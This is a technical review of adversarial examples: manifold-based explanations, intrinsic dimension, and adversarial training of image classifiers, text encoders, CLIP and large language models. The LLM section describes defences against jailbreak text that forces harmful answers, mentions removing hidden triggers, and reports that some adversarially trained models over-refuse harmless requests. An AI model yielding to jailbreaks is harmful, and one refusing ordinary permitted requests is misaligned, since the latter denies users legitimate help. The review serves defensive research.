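Ordinary attacks on standard image networks seem mostly to push images off the data manifold, though the manifold can only be estimated. But random noise also pushes images off the manifold, and standard networks tolerate it well. Attackers can also find adversarial examples on the manifold. So leaving the manifold is neither sufficient nor necessary to fool a network. It also doesn't determine where an image's embedding goes, since cluster leaping can put the embedding of an off-manifold image in the middle of an ordinary cluster.

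### How researchers estimate the manifold

Researchers know a data manifold exactly only when they build it, from data such as points on a sphere, or letters drawn in fixed fonts and then shifted and rotated. For photographs, they have to estimate the manifold, usually with a network that generates images.

An autoencoder is one network that can estimate the data manifold. Its encoder compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The estimate is the surface formed by all the images the decoder can produce, which has at most k dimensions. Other generative models give a surface in the same way.

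Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, treat the data manifold as flat near each image. They slightly change each of the k numbers in the image's code, one at a time, decode the result and record how the image changes. These k changes span a flat patch, so any perturbation δ can be split into a part δ_on along the patch and a part δ_off perpendicular to it.

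A cruder method fits one flat surface to the whole data set, using the directions in which the data vary most. The result can be badly wrong if the manifold curves. For example, the centre of a circle lies in the same plane as the circle, so the method would treat it as on the manifold, although it is one radius away from every data point.

The verdict also depends on k, which the researcher chooses. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used a code of 128 numbers and trained the autoencoder only on aeroplanes and cars, so a photograph of a frog would probably count as off the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the intrinsic dimension of a single CIFAR-10 class at only about 20. If they are right, many of the 128 directions that count as "on" lead to images that no camera would take. (Shamir and colleagues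 accept that their estimate may have too many dimensions.)

The estimates are also too coarse to show whether a particular image lies on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 photograph and its reconstruction, although the mean squared error they list implies about 0.55 (√(3,072 × 0.0001)). Their adversarial perturbations had an average length of about 0.30. By either figure, a photograph is on average further from the estimated surface than from its own adversarial version. The estimates may still show which directions run along the manifold.

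### Most directions lead off a thin manifold

If the manifold has 20 dimensions and the image space has 3,072, a random direction has about 0.65% (20/3,072) of its squared length along the manifold and makes an angle of about 85 degrees with it. Almost any small change that isn't chosen carefully will therefore leave the manifold.

Standard training also does little to control what the network does out there. Take a linear model with the score w · x, and suppose that the last 3,000 values of every training input are zero. The gradient for each weight is a multiple of the corresponding input value, so the last 3,000 weights never move from their random starting values. They have no effect on natural accuracy. But if their average size is 0.01, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can use them to shift the score by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.94. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights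 a little at each step, would slowly reduce this.)

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) proves that the gap between the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension of the data makes two-layer networks with standard training more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The gap doesn't affect their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* describes an experiment in which the off-manifold directions are known. Pixels with a constant value were added to CIFAR-10 images, so any change to those pixels moves an image off the manifold. The extra pixels raised a ResNet-18's natural accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63% but made the network less robust to iterative attacks. Resetting them to their original values after the attack undid most of the damage. This doesn't make the ordinary pixels safe, since an attacker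 who couldn't change the added pixels would concentrate on the rest.

The geometric argument explains why adversarial examples tend to be off the manifold, but not why they fool the network. Gaussian noise is just as likely to move an input off the manifold, but standard networks tolerated it in Su and colleagues' experiments, even when the noise was at least as large as the perturbation in a successful attack.

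### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model to explain how standard training creates this weakness. In a simplified picture of the model, all natural photographs are points on a flat sheet at height 0, with cats and dogs in different places. The vertical direction stands for the thousands of directions that leave the manifold. The decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than standing upright between them as one might expect. Everything above the boundary counts as "cat".

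Training produces this boundary in two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, every misclassified photograph pulls the boundary towards itself, so the boundary moves close to the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly down under the cats and slightly up over the dogs. The network also learns to change its score steeply in the vertical direction, because this lets shallow dimples separate neighbouring photographs.

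An attacker can make a classifier label a cat image "dog" by moving the image a tiny distance down through the decision boundary. The result looks like a cat with some noise, because the attack hasn't moved it any closer to the real dog images.

On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, because the network must still classify an image of a cat as a cat after an attack has pushed it off the manifold. The boundary then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring images, and the network may misclassify small groups of them, which would lower natural accuracy. Deeper dimples also increase the distance to the boundary perpendicular to the manifold, while the distance along the manifold stays about the same. The gradient therefore tilts towards the manifold, which would explain why perturbations computed on robust networks look more like the target class.

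Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. With CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But the boundary was already quite close to the images at the start, and the falling distance could equally mean that the network was learning fragile features.

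### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

Their main test on real images uses PGD, but projects the gradient before each step, either onto the flat patch around the image or onto the directions perpendicular to it. The attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

On CIFAR-10, attacks confined to the estimated manifold needed an average ℓ2 distance of 1.87, compared with only 0.305 for attacks confined to off-manifold directions. The usual ℓ2 budget for this data set is 0.5, so a typical on-manifold attack would exceed it. The off-manifold perturbations were faint noise around the object, while the on-manifold ones altered the object itself, for example by shortening and recolouring an aeroplane's wings until it looked more like a bird. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were too faint to see clearly.

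The next table compares these distances with the direction of ordinary PGD perturbations. The second and third columns give a perturbation's length divided by the length of its on-manifold part, so a higher number means a smaller share of the perturbation runs along the manifold.

| Data set | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for PGD | Distance for on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD | Distance for off-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD |
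|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

Restricting an attack to off-manifold directions barely increases the perturbation it needs, so the smallest successful perturbations clearly lie mostly off the estimated manifold. But PGD perturbations were less aligned with the manifold than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and were more aligned with it on MNIST and ImageNet.

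The last two columns add little independent evidence. If a network is roughly linear near an image, confining the attack to the manifold should multiply the distance by the ratio in the third column, and the measured values are close to that. Shamir and colleagues also found that the on-manifold part of a PGD perturbation produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores on the three data sets. In a linear network, that share would be one divided by the square of the ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%.

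A network whose gradients pointed in random directions would have produced much the same results. The results therefore support the simple point that more directions lead off the manifold than along it, but they are weak evidence for the more specific claim that training builds up steep gradients at right angles to the manifold.

### Other objections to the dimpled model

Adversarial perturbations look noisy partly because of the choice of norm. An ℓ∞ attack with sign steps changes a background pixel by as much as a pixel on the object, even if the gradient at the background pixel is tiny. Shamir and colleagues note that ℓ2 perturbations follow the outline of the object and look much less random. A perturbation can therefore look like noise without being perpendicular to the data manifold.

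They also offer a geometric explanation of why Ilyas and colleagues' network, trained only on relabelled adversarial examples, could still classify ordinary images. Suppose ordinary images lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary is at −1 under the cats and +1 over the dogs. The attack moves each cat to −2, with the new label "dog", and each dog to +2, with the new label "cat". A second network could fit these relabelled images with the same boundary, and it would then classify ordinary images correctly.

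But nothing in the training data forces the second boundary to lie there. The network could instead learn to label everything shaped like a cat a "dog", which would fit the perturbed images perfectly but get every ordinary image wrong. Crawford and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for the dimpled model. In their version of the experiment, a new network learned almost nothing from perturbations that fooled only one network. In the dimpled model, only crossing the boundary matters, so it is hard to see why a network should learn so much less from these perturbations than from ordinary ones. The model also doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem.

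They also claim that adversarial training changes the boundary as a whole only slightly. This fits poorly with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust networks behave differently far outside the perturbation budget.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses synthetic data whose manifold is known exactly. The two classes are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. An attack that keeps a point's distance from the centre fixed therefore stays on the data manifold. A trained network made no mistakes on millions of random points, yet this kind of attack still found misclassified points close to where it started.

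Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that isn't vanishingly small. Of all regions of a given area, a round cap is furthest from the other points on average. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of a sphere of radius 1 is only about 0.10 from a typical point. For a cap that covers one millionth of the sphere, the distance is still only about 0.21. Two random points are about 1.41 apart. So a network would have to be almost perfect for its errors to be far from most inputs.

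How strong this effect is for photographs depends on their intrinsic dimension. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error region covering 1% of the surface can be about 0.5 from a typical point, five times as far as on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. If natural images vary in only about 20 directions, the effect is much weaker for them, at least for attacks that stay on the manifold.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for adversarial images on the data manifold. They used synthetic letters, whose manifold is known, and datasets such as Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), whose manifold they approximated with generative models. Their attack changed an image's latent code instead of its pixels, so the decoded image stayed on the manifold. It found adversarial examples there, although ordinary attacks mostly produced examples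 off the manifold.

They regard the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, because an image on the manifold could have appeared in the test set. Training on such images also reduced the ordinary test error. Robustness to ordinary attacks, however, did not depend on how well a network generalised.

This distinction helps us understand the tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy, because the two kinds of adversarial example may affect training differently. But it applies only if the attack hasn't changed the true label, for example by turning an aeroplane into something people would call a bird.

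### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to explain why the effects of adversarial training vary between kinds of model. Vision models become much more robust but lose accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into an embedding, gain less robustness but lose little or no accuracy. The paper also studies decoders such as LLaMA-2, which generate text one piece at a time.

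They estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer with the two-nearest-neighbour method. For every embedding, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, this ratio exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half the time on a line, but only once in 1,024 cases in ten dimensions. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios. (Other researchers have used a local version of intrinsic dimension to detect adversarial examples.)

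In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the work, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) divide the intrinsic dimension by the number of values in the layer. A low result means the embeddings occupy few of the available directions, so an attack should be more likely to move an embedding out of them. To check this, they fit a flat surface to the layer's embeddings of ordinary inputs and measure how far the embeddings of attacked inputs lie from it.

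Here, "manifold" means a surface of embeddings in one layer, not the data manifold in input space. An attacked input could be close to this surface in one layer and far from it in the next. The flat fit also has the weakness shown in the circle example.

In the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the relative intrinsic dimension fell with depth, and attacked inputs moved further from the data manifold. In three vision models on CIFAR-10 and three decoders, the dimension rose with depth and the distance generally fell, with the largest distances in the early layers. The two trends did not match exactly, since the distance peaked slightly after the first layer in four of these six models.

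Altinisik and colleagues also claim that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold ones improve natural accuracy. Standard adversarial training perturbs the input or the first layer. In vision models, the first layer has a low relative dimension, so the attacks mostly leave the manifold, and the network becomes robust but loses some accuracy. In encoders, the first layer has a high relative dimension, which would explain why they gain less robustness.

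If this is right, adversarial training should make an encoder more robust when it perturbs a later layer. The paper's method, SMAAT, perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. In encoders this is the last layer, so SMAAT perturbs the embedding just before the final classifier and trains only that classifier. The table compares it with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then average accuracy under three attacks that replace words with similar ones.

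| Model and data set | Standard | FreeLB++ (first layer) | SMAAT (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 94.5% / 34.2% | 95.1% / 47.1% | 94.6% / 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 92.2% / 8.7% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 92.2% / 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 97.0% / 8.0% | 95.6% / 10.6% | 97.0% / 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 94.7% / 30.5% | 95.6% / 55.8% | 94.6% / 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB film reviews | 94.0% / 3.8% | 94.3% / 18.1% | 93.5% / 72.9% |
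| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 97.9% / 15.7% | 97.0% / 39.9% | 98.0% / 82.6% |

SMAAT was far more robust in every case. The evidence that first-layer attacks improve natural accuracy is weak. FreeLB++ raised natural accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four cases and lowered it by 0.9 and 1.4 points on Yelp. With 1,000 test texts, a one-point change is a difference of ten texts.

Altinisik and colleagues also perturbed BERT at eight depths on the Yelp reviews, and robustness rose with depth while natural accuracy hardly changed. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and in LLaMA-2, adversarial training of the last layer did no better than standard training. Both results agree with the theory, but depth and intrinsic dimension change together, so these experiments can't separate their effects. The vision transformer result also has a simpler explanation, which is that perturbing only the last embedding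 does little to train the earlier layers to amplify small changes in the image less.

SMAAT raised BERT's robust accuracy on Yelp from 8.0% to 75.9% by retraining only the classifier, which left the embeddings unchanged. The gain may be this large because the attacked embeddings were only just across the old decision boundary. The new classifier's probabilities may also be too extreme to be useful to the attacks, which choose words by how much they change those probabilities. If so, the gain would resemble that of some image defences, which looked robust because they hid the gradients that attacks use.

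SMAAT also did well on other tasks, though unevenly. Altinisik and colleagues trained filters to recognise harmful prompts, then attacked the filters by adding strings of characters to the prompts. SMAAT raised a BERT filter's detection rate from 0% to 100% on one set of prompts and from 26.4% to 51.6% on another, where FreeLB++ reached 48.5%.

According to the 2024 version, SMAAT takes 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but according to the 2025 abstract, it takes 25–33% less time than standard training.

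### The images that a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues define a manifold using the network's outputs instead of the data. A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. For cats, this set may include photographs of cats, but also any other image that the network classifies as a cat with that probability.

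To sample it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They measure the dimension of the resulting samples with the two-nearest-neighbour method and with the participation ratio:

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth main direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. If one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio drops to 3.6. The nearest-neighbour method needs a very large number of samples in high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

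For a standard WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the other dimension estimate was at least 500. For photographs of one class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They conclude that a network confidently classifies as cats exponentially many images that people would not recognise as cats.

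The same gap appears in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For full-sized images, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was just as high when the text was a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench catalogue, more robust networks had lower dimensions. The most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. The samples themselves also changed:

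| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of selected classes | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Not recognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable |

ImageNet networks showed the same downward trend. Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks can't become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds have as few dimensions as human concepts. They reason that a high-dimensional set fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space, and the expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

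(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a very flat ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. But a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, so the simplified model alone doesn't explain adversarial examples.

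"Manifold" is a loose term for this set. If the probability changes continuously with the image, even an image slightly above 0.9 has neighbours in every direction that are also above 0.9, so the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The measurements describe how the samples spread out rather than the dimension of the set.

That spread depends on how the search works. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a standard network classifies the noise as a cat after only a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their ratio must be close to 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues found that the search travelled the shortest distance for networks with high-dimensional sets. They treat this as a successful prediction, but the procedure would produce some of the correlation by itself.

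The 0.9 threshold is also much harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60–70%, while standard networks give 95% or more. Multiplying a robust network's logits by a constant above 1 would bring more images above 0.9 without changing its predictions or robust accuracy. Repeating the comparison with thresholds matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

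The recognisable samples are harder to dismiss, and they are consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' inverted images. They are also evidence against the idea that adversarial training only deepens dimples near the data, because the search starts from noise, far from any photograph. But the sets of the most robust networks don't closely follow the data manifold. Their main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

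Nobody trained these 18 networks to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds, so the correlation doesn't establish that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could produce the lower dimension and the robustness separately. A direct test would be to penalise the dimension during training, without adversarial examples, and then attack the network with AutoAttack.

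## What does adversarial training do to text models and pretrained image encoders?

Adversarial training often raises the natural accuracy of text models but usually lowers that of image classifiers. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the difference to intrinsic dimension, but the training procedure differs too. Gradient attacks such as PGD require inputs that can vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel, and an attacker can't change a word by a small amount.

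Text models do contain such values just after the input. The model looks up each word (or piece of a word, called a token) in a table that gives it the same vector in every text, called a word embedding. The network starts its computation from these word embeddings, whereas the embeddings from the penultimate layer come near the end. Researchers perturb the word embeddings, or the activations of a later layer, instead of the words.

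### Perturbing word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. They join the word embeddings of a text into one long vector s and add

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The perturbation r is a single step of length ε in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label y, much like FGSM with an ℓ2 budget. Training minimises the loss on the original text plus the loss at the perturbed embeddings s + r.

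A text model could escape this training in a way that an image model can't, because it learns its own word embeddings. If it made them all 100 times longer and the next layer divided by 100, its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would have only a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalise the embedding vₖ of every word k:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

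E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance over the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency. The model can still move word embeddings relative to each other, but it can't scale them all up together. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy on IMDB film reviews, where the error rate was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

They also tested virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the predicted probabilities, as the second term of TRADES does. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled texts. The table shows error rates on ordinary test texts.

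| Training | IMDB (film reviews) | Elec (product reviews) | RCV1 (news) | DBpedia (encyclopaedia) | Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 0.90% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 0.79% | 16.8% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 0.76% | 19.1% |

The IMDB error rate of 5.91% was on a par with the best published at the time. Random perturbations of labelled and unlabelled reviews lowered the error to 6.78%, so some of the gain came from using unlabelled reviews and from perturbing the embeddings at all. The rest came from choosing the direction of the perturbations adversarially. Virtual adversarial training made results worse on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

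### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Adversarial training also rearranged the word embeddings. Miyato and colleagues first trained their networks to predict the next word, which tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns, so they ended up close together. After standard training on the film reviews, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", at a cosine distance of 0.361. After adversarial training it was 19th, at 0.463, and "good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Training with random perturbations had little effect on these distances.

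If "good" and "bad" are close together, a small perturbation can move one most of the way to the other and reverse the meaning of a review. Training can reduce this risk by moving the two words apart. It can't do the same for an image classifier, because the input images are fixed. After adversarial training, the neighbours of "good" were words such as "decent", "great" and "nice", which would rarely change the verdict of a review. This evidence covers only a few words, but it is consistent with the lower error rates.

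Miyato and colleagues propose the method purely as a regulariser (a way to reduce overfitting). They don't claim that it stops attacks, since a perturbed embedding usually matches no word and someone who can only type text can't produce it.

### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied the same idea to BERT and RoBERTa while fine-tuning them for particular tasks. Ordinary PGD training with three steps computes three gradients to find a perturbation and a fourth to update the weights. But each pass through the network can supply the gradient for the weights along with the gradient for the perturbation. FreeLB keeps both, and updates the weights once with the average:

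(1/K) · Σ ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

X holds the word embeddings, δ₀ is a random perturbation, and each later δₜ adds one PGD step to the one before. With K = 3, the network trains on three perturbed versions of each text in three passes. Zhu and colleagues don't normalise the embeddings.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa's score rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical that has 8,500 training sentences. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, it rose only from 90.2 to 90.6. One would expect a regulariser to help more when there is less training data, and Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training helped image classifiers when images were scarce. However, BERT's score fell slightly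 on MRPC, the smallest of these three tasks, with 3,700 examples.

FreeLB also made the networks less sensitive to perturbed embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 PGD steps to find the largest rise in loss near each text. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00014 with FreeLB and 0.00061 with standard training.

They argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change words. That holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of the replacement words, and a small budget may not reach any of them. For example, Altinisik and colleagues' word-swapping attacks on Yelp reviews still fooled BERT most of the time after it was trained with the related method FreeLB++. Stability close to each word embedding therefore seems to give limited protection against word swaps.

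### Large language models

Researchers returned to adversarial training to make large language models refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has added text designed to overcome the refusal. Searching for such text is slow because the attack has to try many combinations of tokens. One common method needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the token embeddings instead. The attack may move each one by about 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, and it takes ten gradient steps towards a harmful answer ŷ. Their method CAT then minimises

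−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The first two terms make a refusal y more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the perturbation δ. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations, with prompts x_u and answers y_u. Without such a term, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, uses no harmless conversations. It keeps the model close to its original behaviour by comparing its probabilities with those of a frozen copy.

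Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searched for adversarial text. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it made five models with 2 to 7 billion weights much more resistant to attacks made of real text, and that the models stayed useful on standard tests. So training on perturbations that match no text can help a model resist real-text attacks, at least the ones they tried.

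Adversarial training can make a language model refuse harmless requests, and standard tests can miss this. Researchers had been testing safety with the chat format that users see, but general knowledge without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the chat format for harmless requests, the model trained with R2D2 often refused them. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused substantially fewer. The test used only 40 harmless requests, phrased like the harmful ones in the training data.

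Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights, to remove hidden triggers and to resist attacks that were absent from training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses it as a baseline for a newer defence, gives the objective as

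min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ < 6 of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

Here f is the part of the model before the perturbation, g is the part after it, y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The attack shifts the activations to make the harmful answer more likely, and training updates the model to make the harmless answer more likely despite that shift. This mainly teaches g to tolerate shifted activations. It does little to reduce how far a change in the prompt shifts them, which may be why that implementation perturbs the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. The objective also has no term for ordinary tasks. Unless a developer adds one, like the third term in CAT, only testing can show whether the model still does those tasks well.

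None of these methods has solved the problem. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) write in *MixAT* that attacks can still consistently force harmful answers from leading models. Their method trains on both continuous perturbations and adversarial text.

### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs so that matching images and captions get similar embeddings. To classify an image x, a user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the text t whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, cos(φ(x), ψ(t)). This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no additional training for those classes. The text embeddings serve as the weight vectors of a classifier's last layer, and the user can change them by writing different texts.

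Adversarial training from scratch on so much data would take a lot of compute, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained image encoder instead. But it is hard to keep its embeddings aligned with the embeddings of texts not used in fine-tuning.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which ties each perturbed image z to the text of its label y:

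L_TeCoA = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y)) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) )

The sum runs over the classes in the fine-tuning data, usually the 1,000 of ImageNet. Mao and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose by an average of over 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other data sets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that their training attack was mild, with a budget of 1/255 and two PGD steps. Later comparisons mostly use ten steps.

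Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder φ_org gives the clean image:

L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂²

The formula resembles Na and colleagues' pivot loss, which a network could lower by shrinking all its embeddings. That doesn't work here because the target comes from a frozen encoder, so it doesn't shrink.

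### Why FARE should disturb the embeddings less

Suppose the fine-tuning data have two classes, "cat" and "dog", with text embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The text "grass" has the embedding (0, 0, 1), and a photograph of a cat on grass has the image embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). If fine-tuning changed the image embedding to (0.6, 0, −0.8), its cosines with "cat" and "dog" would stay at 0.6 and 0, so the TeCoA loss would not change. But its cosine with "grass" would drop from 0.8 to −0.8. Under FARE, the same change would give a loss of 1.6² = 2.56.

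The TeCoA loss also doesn't depend on an embedding's length, because a cosine depends only on direction. Making this embedding ten times longer wouldn't change the TeCoA loss, but would add 9² = 81 to FARE's. Length doesn't affect zero-shot classification either, but it does affect models such as LLaVA, which feed CLIP's image embeddings into a language model without rescaling them.

The unperturbed image is itself one of the images within the budget, so a small FARE loss guarantees that the clean embedding has hardly moved. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine with *any* text then changes by at most

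(2 / ‖φ_org(x)‖₂) · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖₂

If the original embeddings have length 10 and fine-tuning moves each by 0.5, the cosine similarity between any two of them changes by at most 0.1. This bound holds only for images where the loss is small, and training on ImageNet may not make it small for images very different from those in ImageNet.

### Natural and robust accuracy compared

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP encoder with both methods on ImageNet, then tested it on 13 other data sets. They used only the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The last three columns of the table are averages over the 13 data sets.

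| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, natural | Other data sets, natural | Other data sets, robust at 2/255 | Other data sets, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

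TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels. At a training budget of 2/255, it beats the original encoder on clean ImageNet images. On other datasets, it loses more clean accuracy than FARE at that budget (13.1 points versus 6.1), as the argument about unseen texts implies.

FARE's advantage in robustness is less clear. With a training budget of 2/255, it is 6.5 points behind TeCoA against the stronger attack. With 4/255, it leads by half a point, but that lead comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which every encoder, including the original, does little better than guessing. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. The most favourable comparison for FARE is across budgets, where FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in each of the last three columns.

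Some datasets also had much larger losses than the averages suggest. On images of different car models, natural accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE, both trained at 2/255. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to about 26% with either method. Satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs, so FARE may have failed to preserve their original embeddings.

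Schlarmann and colleagues also put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. LLaVA's average score for describing images and answering questions about them was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA (again trained at 2/255). The gap fits the argument about length, although TeCoA's changes to the direction of embeddings would also hurt LLaVA.

### Other work on encoders

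Three other methods combine or refine the two approaches. Like FARE, they all keep the fine-tuned encoder close to the original model in some way. PMG-AFT trains on labelled adversarial images and keeps the predictions close to the original CLIP's. Instead of labelled ImageNet images, AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), uses captioned web images, which are closer to CLIP's original training data. It keeps both the embeddings and the predictions near the original ones. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far image embeddings drift and uses the text encoder's responses to adapt the limit to each image.

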